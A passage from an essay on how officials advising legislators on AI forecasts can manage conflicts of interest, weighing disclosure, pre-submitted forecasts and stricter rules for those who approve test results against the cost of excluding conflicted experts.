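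The official answers the charge of repeating marketing with the tests and the separate list of company forecasts, and the charge of hiding a donor with the last paragraph. Naming the dissenters and letting them write their own case makes it harder to claim that the official picked experts to fit the conclusion. The promise to move the dates gives legislators something to check within a year, which AGI forecasts usually don't provide.

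The coin-jar results suggest that an official who has disclosed the foundation's money may feel freer to stress the early dates. The forecasters should therefore submit their numbers before the official starts writing, and a colleague with no tie to the foundation should approve the summary.

The longer version takes months of testing and is much duller. Newspapers would probably report its range as "AGI by 2029", and a legislator who wanted to do nothing would quote 2041. It is still the better briefing, because the range is what the official knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treated a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

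### Whom strict rules would exclude

The main objection to these safeguards is that applying them strictly would leave governments with few experts. Barrios and colleagues judged 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, to be potentially conflicted, most often because the authors relied on restricted data or worked for an interested organisation. They declined to recommend banning such ties because research also benefits from them. The share is probably higher in frontier AI, where a few labs hold the models and a few donors have paid for much of the outside safety research.

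Exclusion can harm an institution, as the American testing centre shows. In August 2026, after Collin Burns and his successor had both gone, Khanna complained that the centre had been unable to keep "the stable leadership needed to fulfill its mission".

It makes sense to reserve the strictest rules for people who approve test results or award contracts, and to ask only for disclosure from advisers. A legislature can hear an adviser with ties to a lab alongside one without them, but it usually gets only one official test result.

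No safeguard will satisfy critics who object to the conclusion. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the UN chose the members of its AI panel, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The United States still complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. Its representative also said that America would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. More transparency could have met the complaint about selection, but it would hardly have met the objection to ceding authority.

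The same goes for Deborah Raji's complaint about the message of Horizon's fellows, which an official can answer only by arguing about priorities. Safeguards help more with people who haven't made up their minds. There seem to be plenty of them, since roughly a quarter of Americans in Politico's September 2026 poll called AI leaders' warnings neither sincere nor marketing.
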